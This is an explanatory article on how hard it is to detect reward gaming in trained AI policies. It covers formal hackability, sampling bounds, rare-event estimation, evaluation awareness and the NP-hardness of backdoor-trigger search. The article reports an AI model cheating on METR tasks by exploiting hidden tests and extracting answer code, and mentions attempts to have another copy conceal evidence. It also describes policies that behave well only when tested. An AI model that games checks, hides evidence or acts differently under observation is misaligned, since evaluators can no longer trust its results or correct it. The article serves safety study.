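# The computational difficulty of detecting that a trained policy is gaming its reward

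## What does it mean to detect that a policy is gaming its reward?

Reward gaming, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, is behaviour that earns a trained AI system a high score on the measure used in its training but fails to do what its designers wanted. It arises in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out behaviour, receives a numerical score for it and shifts towards whatever scored higher. Designers can seldom compute how well a system does what they want, so they train it on a score they can compute, which may not match their aims. Checking a particular trained system for gaming takes computation, whether by running tests, analysing the system's internals or reading the reasoning it writes down. How much computation is needed, and whether any feasible amount is enough, is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

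A measurement from June 2026 shows how much can depend on the answer. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release to estimate its "50% time horizon". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes this as the time humans need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators estimate how long a human expert would take on each task and then fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the model's successes and failures.

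GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one case the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted the detected cheating as failure, its usual practice, the estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR regarded none of these numbers as a robust measurement. It based its view that the model was not far beyond its rivals on the long-term trend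 and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

The three estimates come from the same set of runs, and all rely on METR's list of detected cheats. An unnoticed exploit counts as an honest success in all three, so if METR missed some, even the 11.3-hour figure is probably too high. The score was METR's own, not the reward OpenAI used to train the model. The case shows that the model exploited a computable score, but not what in training produced the habit.

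### Proxies and hackable pairs

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, for a function that decides whether a whole number is prime. The developer rewards the agent according to the fraction of ten test numbers that the function gets right. The *policy* is the agent, seen as a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The *intended objective* is a function that works for every number users will give it, and the *proxy reward* is the fraction of the ten tests passed. A function that searches for divisors earns the full reward, but so does one that only looks up the ten test numbers in a table of answers. If the agent can edit the test file, almost any function can earn the full reward.

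In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of this kind are not a safe reward, even though a program checks the answer and there is no human judge to flatter. Because automatic checks are narrow, they argue, a checker that looks only at final answers may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. They also list coding agents rewriting tests as a known form of gaming. In their general account, any evaluator compresses a rich objective into a simple score, and training then pushes the policy to exploit whatever the score leaves out.

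How good would a proxy have to be for gaming to be impossible? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this question its first formal treatment. Their setting is an environment with finitely many states and actions and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each state, and the value J(π) of a policy π is the total reward that it collects on average, with later rewards discounted. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

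J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward R₁ and a true reward R₂ are unhackable on a set of policies if the set contains no pair π and π′ for which moving from π to π′ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that may clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room has a true value of 1, a proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because whenever it scores one set of rooms above another, the higher-scoring set is worth at least as much. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much. Small differences in value can also matter. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable.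 If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

The robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Most systems have far more possible policies, which makes unhackability a much more severe restriction. A reward function is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value, and two reward functions are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues proved that any unhackable pair of non-trivial reward functions is equivalent over the set of all stationary policies, which choose actions with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. If the true reward is non-trivial, an unhackable proxy must therefore either rank all these policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value.

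For each state and action, take the expected number of times a policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. These counts are the coordinates of a point representing the policy. The policy's value is the sum of each count multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so it is a linear function of the point, and each reward function defines a direction in which value rises. If two reward functions order policies differently, their directions differ, so some small step raises value under one and lowers it under the other. If the set of policies has volume, meaning that one can move a little way from some policy in any direction, that step leads to another policy in the set, and the pair is hackable.

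The result still holds if we consider only good policies, because the set of policies whose value lies within any fixed margin of the best has volume, as does the set of nearly deterministic policies. It does not hold for finite sets of policies. For any finite set in which at least two policies have different visit counts, and for any true reward, there is a proxy that is unhackable, non-trivial and not equivalent to that reward. The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, so the developer's proxy may not have these properties, even though a network whose weights are stored to finite precision belongs to a finite set of policies.

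These results show that gaming is possible almost everywhere, but they don't tell an auditor, meaning whoever tries to find out whether a trained policy games its reward, whether a particular policy does so. Hackability requires only that two policies of the right kind exist somewhere in a set, and the theorem doesn't determine which policy training will produce. The definition is also symmetric, so a pair of reward functions may count as hackable because some behaviour has a low score and a very good outcome. Skalse and colleagues observe that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change on the way. The definition also sets no minimum on the harm, so a pair that differs only very slightly still counts. Hackability, in their words, is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and the experiments they cite support this: an earlier study by Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies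 by hand for nine settings, and training led to reward hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues advise validating a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it, which is the auditor's task.

### Three detection problems

An auditor judging a single policy needs a definition that applies to one policy. Let x be an input, including any random choices made along the way, and let y be what the policy does in response. Say that the policy *games on x* if y scores above some high threshold on the proxy reward and below some low threshold on the intended objective. Someone has to choose the thresholds, and the intended objective may concern the means as well as the result. For example, even if the answer that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted from hidden source code was correct, the model didn't do what METR intended, which was to work the answer out.

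With this definition, "is the policy gaming its reward?" divides into three problems of quite different difficulty.

The *existence problem* is to decide whether the policy games its reward on at least one input. For the coding agent, an input is any request a user could type. One observed gaming run proves that the policy games, but proving that it never does requires ruling out gaming on every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

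In the *rate problem*, the auditor fixes a distribution of inputs, such as the requests customers send in a typical week, and asks how likely the policy is to game on an input drawn from it. The auditor can estimate this rate by sampling, but ruling out a smaller rate takes more samples. The rate depends on the distribution as well as the policy. METR notes that the prompts in its test setup and the exact wording of its tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so a rate measured on one set of tasks may not hold on another. Even when the rate is too small to measure, the answer to the existence problem may be yes, because the policy may game only on inputs that the distribution almost never produces.

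The *episode problem* is to decide whether the policy gamed its reward in a single run, given the input and the policy's behaviour. METR had to decide this for run after run before it could compute anything else, and errors in these verdicts carry over into any estimate of a rate by sampling. The problem is easy only where somebody can evaluate the intended objective, though it looks the easiest of the three because the evidence is finite and available to the auditor. A reader can spot a table of ten primes at a glance, but an expert may need days to find a flaw that the tests happen to miss in a long program.

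### What the auditor can see

The difficulty also depends on the auditor's access. With *black-box access*, the auditor can run the policy on chosen inputs but sees only the outputs. With *white-box access*, the auditor also has the full description of the network, including all its weights, the numbers set by training. Many current models also write a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, as they work towards an answer, which the auditor may or may not be able to read. METR had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol and could read its raw traces, and OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company.

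White-box access gives an auditor the weights, which determine everything the network will do. With unlimited time, though, an auditor could settle the existence problem for a deterministic policy with only black-box access, by trying every input up to the maximum length. The weights help when time is limited, because the auditor can use them to follow a computation step by step or to work out which small change of input would alter the output most. Since the auditor already has all the information, whether such shortcuts are enough is a question about computation.

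With any kind of access, finding no gaming can mean either that the policy isn't gaming its reward or that the evaluation missed it. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR wrote that its concern could grow if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection, and it considered this impossible to check in an ordinary evaluation before release. The incidents that OpenAI reported included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. (METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR states that this did not change its conclusions.) To *certify* a policy is to establish a stated bound on gaming under stated assumptions, which requires more than finding no gaming.

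### How complexity theory measures difficulty

Complexity theorists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with n, the length of its description in bits. For an auditor with white-box access, the description includes the whole network. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of n steps. Theorists treat such algorithms as efficient because their running times grow far more slowly than exponential ones. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps finishes in 10,000 steps. One that takes 2ⁿ steps, because it tries every string of n bits, would run for about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

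The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which every yes has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the n variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. A proposed assignment is quick to check, though finding one may take a long search. The existence problem has the same form. The proof of a yes is an input on which the policy games its reward, and the auditor checks it by running the policy on that input and scoring the result. This assumes that an efficient algorithm can evaluate the intended objective, at least on a single run. Without such an algorithm, the auditor may be unable to confirm even a real example of gaming.

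*Co-NP* is the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof. "Does the policy behave properly on every input?" is in co-NP because a single bad input proves that the answer is no. Most theorists believe that NP and co-NP differ, which would mean that for some problems in co-NP, some "yes" answers have no short proof. An auditor could then face a policy that behaves properly on every input but has no short proof that it does. Nobody has proved that NP and co-NP differ, or even the weaker conjecture that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm. Hardness results for auditors who have the weights generally rest on one of these conjectures or on a stronger one.

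Some natural questions about policies appear to lie beyond both classes. One example is whether there is a phrase that makes the coding agent cheat on every task it is attached to. Proposing a phrase is no longer enough to prove that the answer is yes, because checking the phrase means going through all the tasks. Questions of the form "is there an x such that for all y ..." and "for every x, is there a y ..." make up the *second level of the polynomial hierarchy*. Each level of the hierarchy adds one more alternation between "there is" and "for all". Theorists believe that these questions would stay hard even for a machine that could answer any NP question in one step.

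All these classes describe the *worst case*. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient algorithm for every instance of it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Many instances may still be easy, and satisfiability solvers routinely solve large formulas from industry. *Average-case hardness* is the stronger property that efficient algorithms fail on typical instances drawn from a stated distribution. Cryptography needs average-case hardness, since a cipher is useless if only a few of its keys are hard to guess. An auditor faces networks produced by training, and a worst-case theorem does not by itself show that those networks are among the hard instances.

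The most demanding notion of a hidden difference also comes from cryptography. Take two distributions over objects of size n, and let an algorithm receive an object from one of them and answer 0 or 1. The distributions are *computationally indistinguishable* if, for every polynomial-time algorithm (including randomized ones), the probability of answering 1 differs between the two by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c. Equivalently, if a fair coin toss decides which distribution the object comes from, no efficient algorithm can guess the result with probability noticeably better than one half.

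Such distributions may differ greatly. For example, a pseudorandom generator is an efficient procedure that might stretch 100 random bits into 200. It can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ strings of that length, a tiny fraction, so an observer with unlimited time could try every 100-bit input and almost always tell the generator's output from truly random strings. Under standard assumptions, no efficient observer can do so as the lengths grow.

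In an audit, one distribution might consist of honestly trained networks and the other of networks that conceal reward gaming. If the two distributions are indistinguishable to someone who reads the weights, every efficient audit of the weights passes both at nearly the same rate, so an audit that passes almost all the honest networks also passes almost all the gaming ones. The same definition applies to anything else the auditor examines, such as the answers to a series of queries or the written trace of a single run. The result can depend on what is examined, since two networks may be impossible to tell apart by their answers but easy to tell apart by their weights.

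## How much gaming can be found by testing on samples?

Estimating how often a policy games its reward can be cheap. Suppose an auditor draws episodes at random from the distribution that the policy will meet in use, and a trusted judge decides for each one whether the policy met the intended objective. Let p be the true rate of gaming and p̂ the fraction of the n sampled episodes in which the judge finds it. Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook result about averages of independent samples, gives

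Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

An auditor needs n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) episodes to estimate the true rate of gaming to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. An error of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400. The size of the input space does not appear in the formula, so 18,400 episodes are enough whether users can type a thousand different prompts or 10^5000. A larger network needs more compute per episode but not more episodes. Finding the exact rate by counting every gamed input is far harder, but an auditor seldom needs the exact rate.

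If the judge finds no gaming at all, the auditor can use a sharper bound. A policy that games at rate p produces n clean episodes in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n clean episodes the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 10,000 clean episodes, the rate could still be about 300 per million. Lowering the bound to one per million takes about three million clean episodes.

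Such a bound certifies the policy if the judge is right, the test episodes come from the same distribution as real use, and the policy behaves the same way in tests and in real use.

### Gaming too rare to sample

Even when all the assumptions hold, the bound may be too weak to be useful. As Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, if the probability of a behaviour is far below 1/n, the average over n samples is almost always zero, and the auditor cannot tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. The difference matters because users' inputs can change. An input that was very rare in the test distribution can become common if somebody searches for prompts that make the model misbehave ("jailbreaks").

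Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the same difficulty: with large task spaces and finite samples, "reward hacking is globally inevitable". In the paper's formal model, several agents, some human and some artificial, start with different beliefs about which of D possible states they are in. They exchange messages until their estimates of an objective's expected value agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Agents with limited computing power can only evaluate the objective at a given state and draw samples from one another's distributions.

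In an earlier version of the paper, Nayebi (2025) proves this with an objective that is 1 at a single state, the needle, and 0 everywhere else. One agent gives the needle probability zero and another gives it ν/2, so the second agent's true expected value is ν/2. If L samples from the second agent all miss the needle, its estimated value is 0. This error of ν/2 is four times the tolerance ε, which Nayebi sets at ν/8. The chance of drawing no needle is (1 − ν/2)^L, which is at least 1 − νL/2, so keeping it below one quarter requires L ≥ 3/(2ν). Nayebi then lets ν shrink like e^(−D), so the required number of samples grows like e^D.

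The first half of this argument is the rule of three again, since finding an event takes roughly as many samples as the reciprocal of its probability. The exponential growth comes entirely from the choice of ν. A large state space doesn't have to contain such a rare needle, and if the D states were equally likely, about D samples would give a good chance of hitting any particular one. With D = 100, the needle's probability is about 10⁻⁴⁴, so a service that handled a trillion requests a day for a trillion days would almost certainly never encounter it. Missing such a state matters only if real use differs from the test distribution or if a single failure would be catastrophic.

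The proposition shows that sampling can miss a rare state with a high loss. It doesn't include a policy trained on a proxy reward, so it doesn't show whether training produces a policy that games its reward in that state, and "inevitable" goes beyond what Nayebi proved. The result also doesn't cover an auditor who can read the policy's weights, because the agents learn about the objective and the distributions only by evaluating and sampling. In a plain-language account, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, Nayebi grants that somebody with enough resources to cover the state space uniformly could avoid reward hacking in this setting.

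Nayebi's practical advice to concentrate testing on the "safety-critical slices" of the state space still holds despite these objections. Suppose one request in a thousand gives a coding agent permission to edit its own tests. A random sample of 10,000 requests will contain about ten of these, and even if all ten episodes are clean, the gaming rate on such requests could still be as high as 26%. If the auditor instead draws all 10,000 episodes from this slice and finds them clean, the gaming rate within the slice is at most 3 in 10,000, so gaming of this kind can affect at most 3 in 10 million of all requests. However, the auditor has to know in advance which slice to test, and unforeseen kinds of gaming get no extra testing.

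### Estimating rare behaviour without observing it

Wu and Hilton asked whether an auditor could estimate the probability of an output too rare to turn up in a sample. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of input text, including random hexadecimal characters and strings of English words. The rare event was a chosen token being the model's top prediction. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution, then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited each estimation method to 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, so plain sampling would usually miss the event.

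One family of methods, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from a different distribution q that makes the event more common and corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability of input x under the original distribution, then

Pr(event) = average over x drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x) if the event happens on x, and 0 otherwise].

If q makes an input a thousand times more likely, that input counts for a thousandth as much when it produces the event. To choose q, Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients, which indicate how much replacing one input token would raise the target's score. Their simpler method treats each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can detect effects that depend on a combination of tokens, as in a model that outputs the target only when the last two tokens match.

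The other family, *activation extrapolation*, runs the model on ordinary samples instead of searching for inputs that cause the event. It records the internal activations just before the output and estimates how often similar activations would produce the target. The main version splits each recorded activation into a part along a direction that favours the target and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The synthetic samples are representative if the two parts are statistically independent.

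Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which depends only on their ratio. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives 1.4. This asymmetry suits an auditor, for whom false reassurance is worse than a false alarm. Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling, which Wu and Hilton represented by the best constant guess. They finalized the methods using four of the distributions, then tried the other four and got qualitatively the same results.

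Importance sampling is the better method, but it has the more serious weakness for an audit. It works only if the search finds inputs that cause the behaviour, so it will probably give an estimate of zero for a policy that games only on inputs nobody can find. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation for that reason, but extrapolation can fail without warning. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), a follow-up in the same setting, notes that the splitting step guarantees only that the two parts are uncorrelated. The parts can still depend on each other when real activations are not Gaussian, which can bias the estimate.

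Extending these experiments to reward gaming would take more work. Every input token was drawn independently, which *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post on the same work, calls "a pretty restrictive choice". Wu and Hilton also rescaled each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities, but an auditor studying a very rare behaviour would have few known probabilities to fit. Finally, a program can recognise a particular token instantly, whereas gaming usually unfolds over a long episode and may take an expert to recognise.

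### When the judge is missing or costly

The auditor has the same difficulty as the designers in evaluating the intended objective. If an expert needs a day to decide whether a long program does what the user wanted, judging 10,000 episodes takes about 40 working years. A budget of 300 expert days can at best bound the rate of gaming at 1%, however many episodes the policy can run.

A judge that costs less than an expert, such as another language model, helps find gaming but is less useful for ruling it out. Suppose it reads 10,000 episodes and passes 9,900. If experts check a random 300 of those 9,900 and find no gaming, the rule of three still allows a gaming rate as high as about 1% among the 9,900, or about 99 episodes. Unless the judge's error rate is known independently, this bound depends on the number of expert verdicts and hardly at all on the number of episodes the judge reads.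 If the judge is the proxy, it passes the gamed episodes by definition.

Another substitute for a trusted judge is a list of checks, one for each thing that could go wrong. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that such lists must fall behind as agents gain tools. In their model, the quality of an agent's work has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent divides limited effort among all N. It weights each covered dimension by a mix of the evaluator's reward and the dimension's true importance, and each uncovered dimension by only a fraction of its true importance. Wang and Huang prove that the agent therefore puts less effort into the uncovered dimensions than is ideal. This adapts a result from economics by Holmström and Milgrom (1991), who showed that workers paid for measurable tasks neglect the ones that are hard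 to measure.

The argument about tools adds an assumption about how N grows. Each of the T tools contributes at least one dimension (whether the agent used it correctly), and so does each pair of tools that interact (whether the agent passed one tool's output properly to the other). If a fixed fraction α of all pairs interact, N is at least T + αT(T − 1)/2. Covering a dimension uses at least some fixed amount of the evaluation budget, so if the budget grows more slowly than T², the covered share K/N tends to zero.

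If every pair of tools interacts (α = 1), ten tools give 55 dimensions and a hundred give 5,050. Evaluators who can run five checks per tool cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. If only a tenth of the pairs interact, a hundred tools give 595 dimensions, and the same 500 checks cover 84% of them. The conclusion also depends on α staying constant as tools are added. If each tool interacts with at most ten others, however many there are, the number of interacting pairs grows only in proportion to the number of tools, and a budget that grows at the same rate can keep up. Wang and Huang defend the assumption that some pairs interact, which is weaker than assuming that a fixed share of them do.

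They consider the objection that one evaluator could judge the whole episode at once, and reply that a single score covers only one dimension (K = 1). The reply fails in their own model, where the intended objective is itself a single number, a weighted sum of the N qualities. An evaluator who reported that sum would give the agent no reason to neglect any of them. Similarly, a trusted judge's yes-or-no verdicts on 10,000 random episodes bound the overall rate of gaming equally well whether the agent has ten tools or a hundred. The argument therefore applies where evaluators check dimensions one by one because nobody can judge the whole episode.

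Wang and Huang also conclude that gaming becomes more severe, without bound, as coverage falls. They base this on their first result, which proves that uncovered dimensions lose effort but not that the loss grows as coverage shrinks. The opposite can happen in their model. Suppose all dimensions matter equally, quality grows as the square root of effort, and the agent gives covered dimensions twice the weight of uncovered ones. Total quality then falls short of the best achievable by 5.7% when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions, by 3.5% when it covers a tenth, and by 0.5% when it covers a hundredth. The shortfall becomes small because the agent gives nearly all dimensions the same weight, as the intended objective does.

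The number of possible interactions is still a good reason to doubt that a long list of passed tests covers an agent with many tools. Whether gaming increases with the number of tools is an empirical question. Wang and Huang propose testing this by giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring its quality on dimensions the evaluation doesn't cover, but they leave the experiment to future work.

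### When the policy recognises a test

More samples or a better judge will not help if the policy behaves well only when somebody is testing it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as a problem of *identifiability*, which is whether data could ever single out one explanation among several. An evaluation is a finite protocol that can produce only certain interaction histories. A policy is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries some information about the evaluation, such as the style of the prompts or the absence of the noise found in real use. A model that has overfitted to the format of its tests meets this definition even if it has no aim of deceiving.

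If the signal reliably indicates a test, a policy that games its reward only outside tests can produce exactly the same distribution of test data as one that always pursues the intended objective. Santos-Grueiro calls this *normative indistinguishability* and concludes that good behaviour in a finite evaluation shows only that a policy belongs to the class of policies that behave well under that evaluation. Unlike a cryptographic result, this one holds even if the auditor has unlimited computing power, because the test data contain no information that separates the two policies.

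The result assumes that the possible policies include one that behaves differently under evaluation, and that the auditor sees only behaviour during the evaluation. To show that the first assumption is realistic, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary supervised training to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply with the rules when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. The model complied perfectly when the signal was explicit but behaved differently when the prompt only implied an evaluation. Because Santos-Grueiro built in this behaviour deliberately, the experiment shows that such policies can exist, but not how often training on a proxy reward produces them.

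The signal's reliability also matters. Santos-Grueiro's definition of awareness requires only some correlation with the evaluation, but two policies are indistinguishable only if the one that games never does so during a test. Suppose a policy mistakes a test for real use with probability m and games at rate g whenever it believes it is in real use. It then games in tests at rate mg, and n test episodes without gaming bound g by about 3/(mn). If m is 1%, 10,000 such episodes still bound g at about 3%. If m is zero, they give no bound. The auditor doesn't know m, but can try to raise it by making tests more like real use.

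An auditor can learn more by judging a random sample of real episodes after the fact, because there is no separate test for the policy to recognise. The rule of three then applies in full to the period sampled, provided that the judge can be trusted and the policy cannot tell which episodes the auditor will pick. But by then any gaming has already reached users. An auditor who wants the answer before deployment, and cannot make tests look like real use to the policy, needs evidence other than the policy's outputs. Santos-Grueiro suggests adding structural or internal signals to behavioural tests.

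## How hard is it to check a policy on every input?

Testing a sample of inputs cannot show whether a policy games its reward on an input outside the sample. To rule this out by testing alone, an auditor would have to try every input, including all 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens. A machine running a billion billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^36.

This rules out exhaustive testing, but an auditor who can read the weights may not need to test. For example, a network that outputs a weighted sum of 1,000 bits has 2^1000 possible inputs, but an auditor can find its largest output in only 1,000 steps by setting each bit with a positive weight to 1 and the others to 0. The number of inputs therefore doesn't prove that checking them all is hard. To show that it is, complexity theorists use a *reduction*, which turns any instance of a problem believed to be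 hard into a question about a network. A fast way of answering the question would then also solve the hard problem.

### Turning a formula into a policy

The usual starting point is 3SAT, a version of satisfiability in which the formula is a list of clauses and each clause joins three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. An assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies the formula if every clause contains at least one true literal. 3SAT is *NP-complete*, which means that it belongs to NP and is also NP-hard. Here is a small instance with three variables and three clauses:

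(x or y or z) and (not-x or y or not-z) and (not-x or not-y or z).

The network in the reduction has one hidden layer of *ReLU* units. Such a unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(s) = max(0, s). Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a construction with four units per clause. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The value ℓ of the literal x is the input x itself, and the value of not-x is 1 − x. A clause with literal values ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ adds the following amount to the output (Soltanalian divides everything by three, which keeps the weights small):

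2·ReLU(ℓ₁ − ½) + 2·ReLU(ℓ₂ − ½) + 2·ReLU(ℓ₃ − ½) − ReLU(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ − 1).

Suppose that k of the three literals are true. The first three terms add up to k, and the last term subtracts k − 1, or nothing if k is 0. A satisfied clause therefore adds 1 and a failed clause adds 0, so the output is the number of satisfied clauses. Now let the policy take a gaming action whenever the output reaches m, the total number of clauses. In the example m is 3, and two assignments give these results:

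| Clause | x = 0, y = 1, z = 0 | x = 1, y = 1, z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x or y or z | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| not-x or y or not-z | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| not-x or not-y or z | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Output | 3 (games) | 2 (does not game) |

Inputs between 0 and 1 stand for no assignment, but they don't break the correspondence. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. With all three inputs at ½, for instance, each clause adds −½. The policy therefore games on some input exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

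Anyone can write down this network quickly, even for a formula with thousands of clauses. An efficient method for deciding whether an arbitrary ReLU network ever reaches a threshold would therefore solve 3SAT efficiently, and with it every problem in NP. An auditor can read every weight of this policy and recognise the gaming action instantly, so the only difficulty is finding an input that causes it. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, an undated web post, gives a similar reduction with inputs of +1 and −1. It also points out that hardness for such a small network carries over to any architecture that contains one. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have networks of this kind inside each layer.

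### Harder questions

The general version of this problem is *reachability*, which means deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets one set of linear conditions and produces an output that meets another. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, credits the complexity result to Katz and colleagues (2017) and to Sälzer and Lange (2021), who showed that the problem is NP-complete even for very simple networks. It is in NP because a list of which units are switched on serves as a short proof. Once the list is fixed, every unit computes a linear function, and a linear program can quickly check whether a suitable input exists. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show that the problem remains NP-complete even for narrow networks with four inputs and four units in each layer.

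Wurm's own result concerns backdoor triggers, which fill a fixed set of input positions with values from a finite alphabet. The problem is to decide whether some trigger forces a chosen output on every input that contains it, as a phrase might make a coding agent cheat on every task. Wurm proves that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above reachability.

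The proof again uses a network that counts satisfied clauses, with some variables forming the trigger and the rest forming the task. Here, though, the policy games its reward whenever at least one clause fails. A trigger therefore works on every task exactly when its values leave no way for the task variables to satisfy the formula. Even confirming a proposed trigger means proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment. An auditor with a perfect verifier could do this in one call. But unless the levels of the hierarchy coincide, no procedure that makes a polynomial number of such calls can decide in every case whether a trigger exists.

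The proof depends on the finite alphabet. Prompts fit the theorem because their tokens come from a finite vocabulary, but many practical methods search for a trigger among continuous values so that they can follow gradients. In Wurm's network, an input of ½ makes a variable and its negation both count as false, which no truth assignment can do. A continuous search can therefore report a trigger when none exists among the permitted inputs. Wurm suggests that this may be why such methods sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. Whether the continuous version is also hard is an open question, and Wurm's paper is a recent single-author preprint.

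Finding the exact rate of gaming is even harder. In the small example, five of the eight assignments satisfy every clause, so the policy games on five eighths of its true-or-false inputs. For larger formulas, finding this fraction means counting satisfying assignments, which is the standard complete problem for the class #P. Toda proved in 1991 that polynomial-time algorithms with access to such counts could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, which includes Wurm's trigger problem.

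Chance in the environment makes exact evaluation hard in the same way. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) studies decision processes that are described succinctly, by the values of many variables instead of a list of every state. A hundred yes-or-no variables can describe 2^100 states. The paper proves that deciding whether a given plan of limited length succeeds with at least a stated probability is complete for PP, a class closely tied to exact counting. The problem is hard because the answer must be exact, which requires distinguishing a rate of zero from a rate of 2^−100. About 18,400 judged episodes are still enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point.

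The networks discussed so far have a fixed number of inputs, but a transformer can read texts of different lengths. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer in which each attention step selects only the highest-scoring position in the text instead of blending many positions. The paper proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text, of any length, is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. If accepting a text stands for gaming on it, this is the existence problem. Theorists have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm solves EXPSPACE-complete problems, whereas for NP-complete problems this is still a conjecture.

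The proof relies on a small transformer's ability to check very long texts. Suppose the text is a list of entries numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111. At each entry, an attention step can fetch the previous number and confirm that the new one is exactly one larger. With n binary digits, a small transformer can thus reject every text that isn't a complete list of 2ⁿ entries. If many such lists follow one another, attention can also fetch the entry with the same number in the previous list and check that it has changed according to fixed rules. The transformer can therefore check the full record of a computer with 2ⁿ memory cells, which can run for 2^(2ⁿ) steps before it stops. So the shortest text the transformer accepts can be at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens long, which is more than 10^308 for n = 10.

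No deployed model reads texts of that length. If the maximum length is at most some fixed power of the network's size, an accepted text is itself a short proof, and the problem is again in NP. The EXPSPACE result applies to policies with no such limit.

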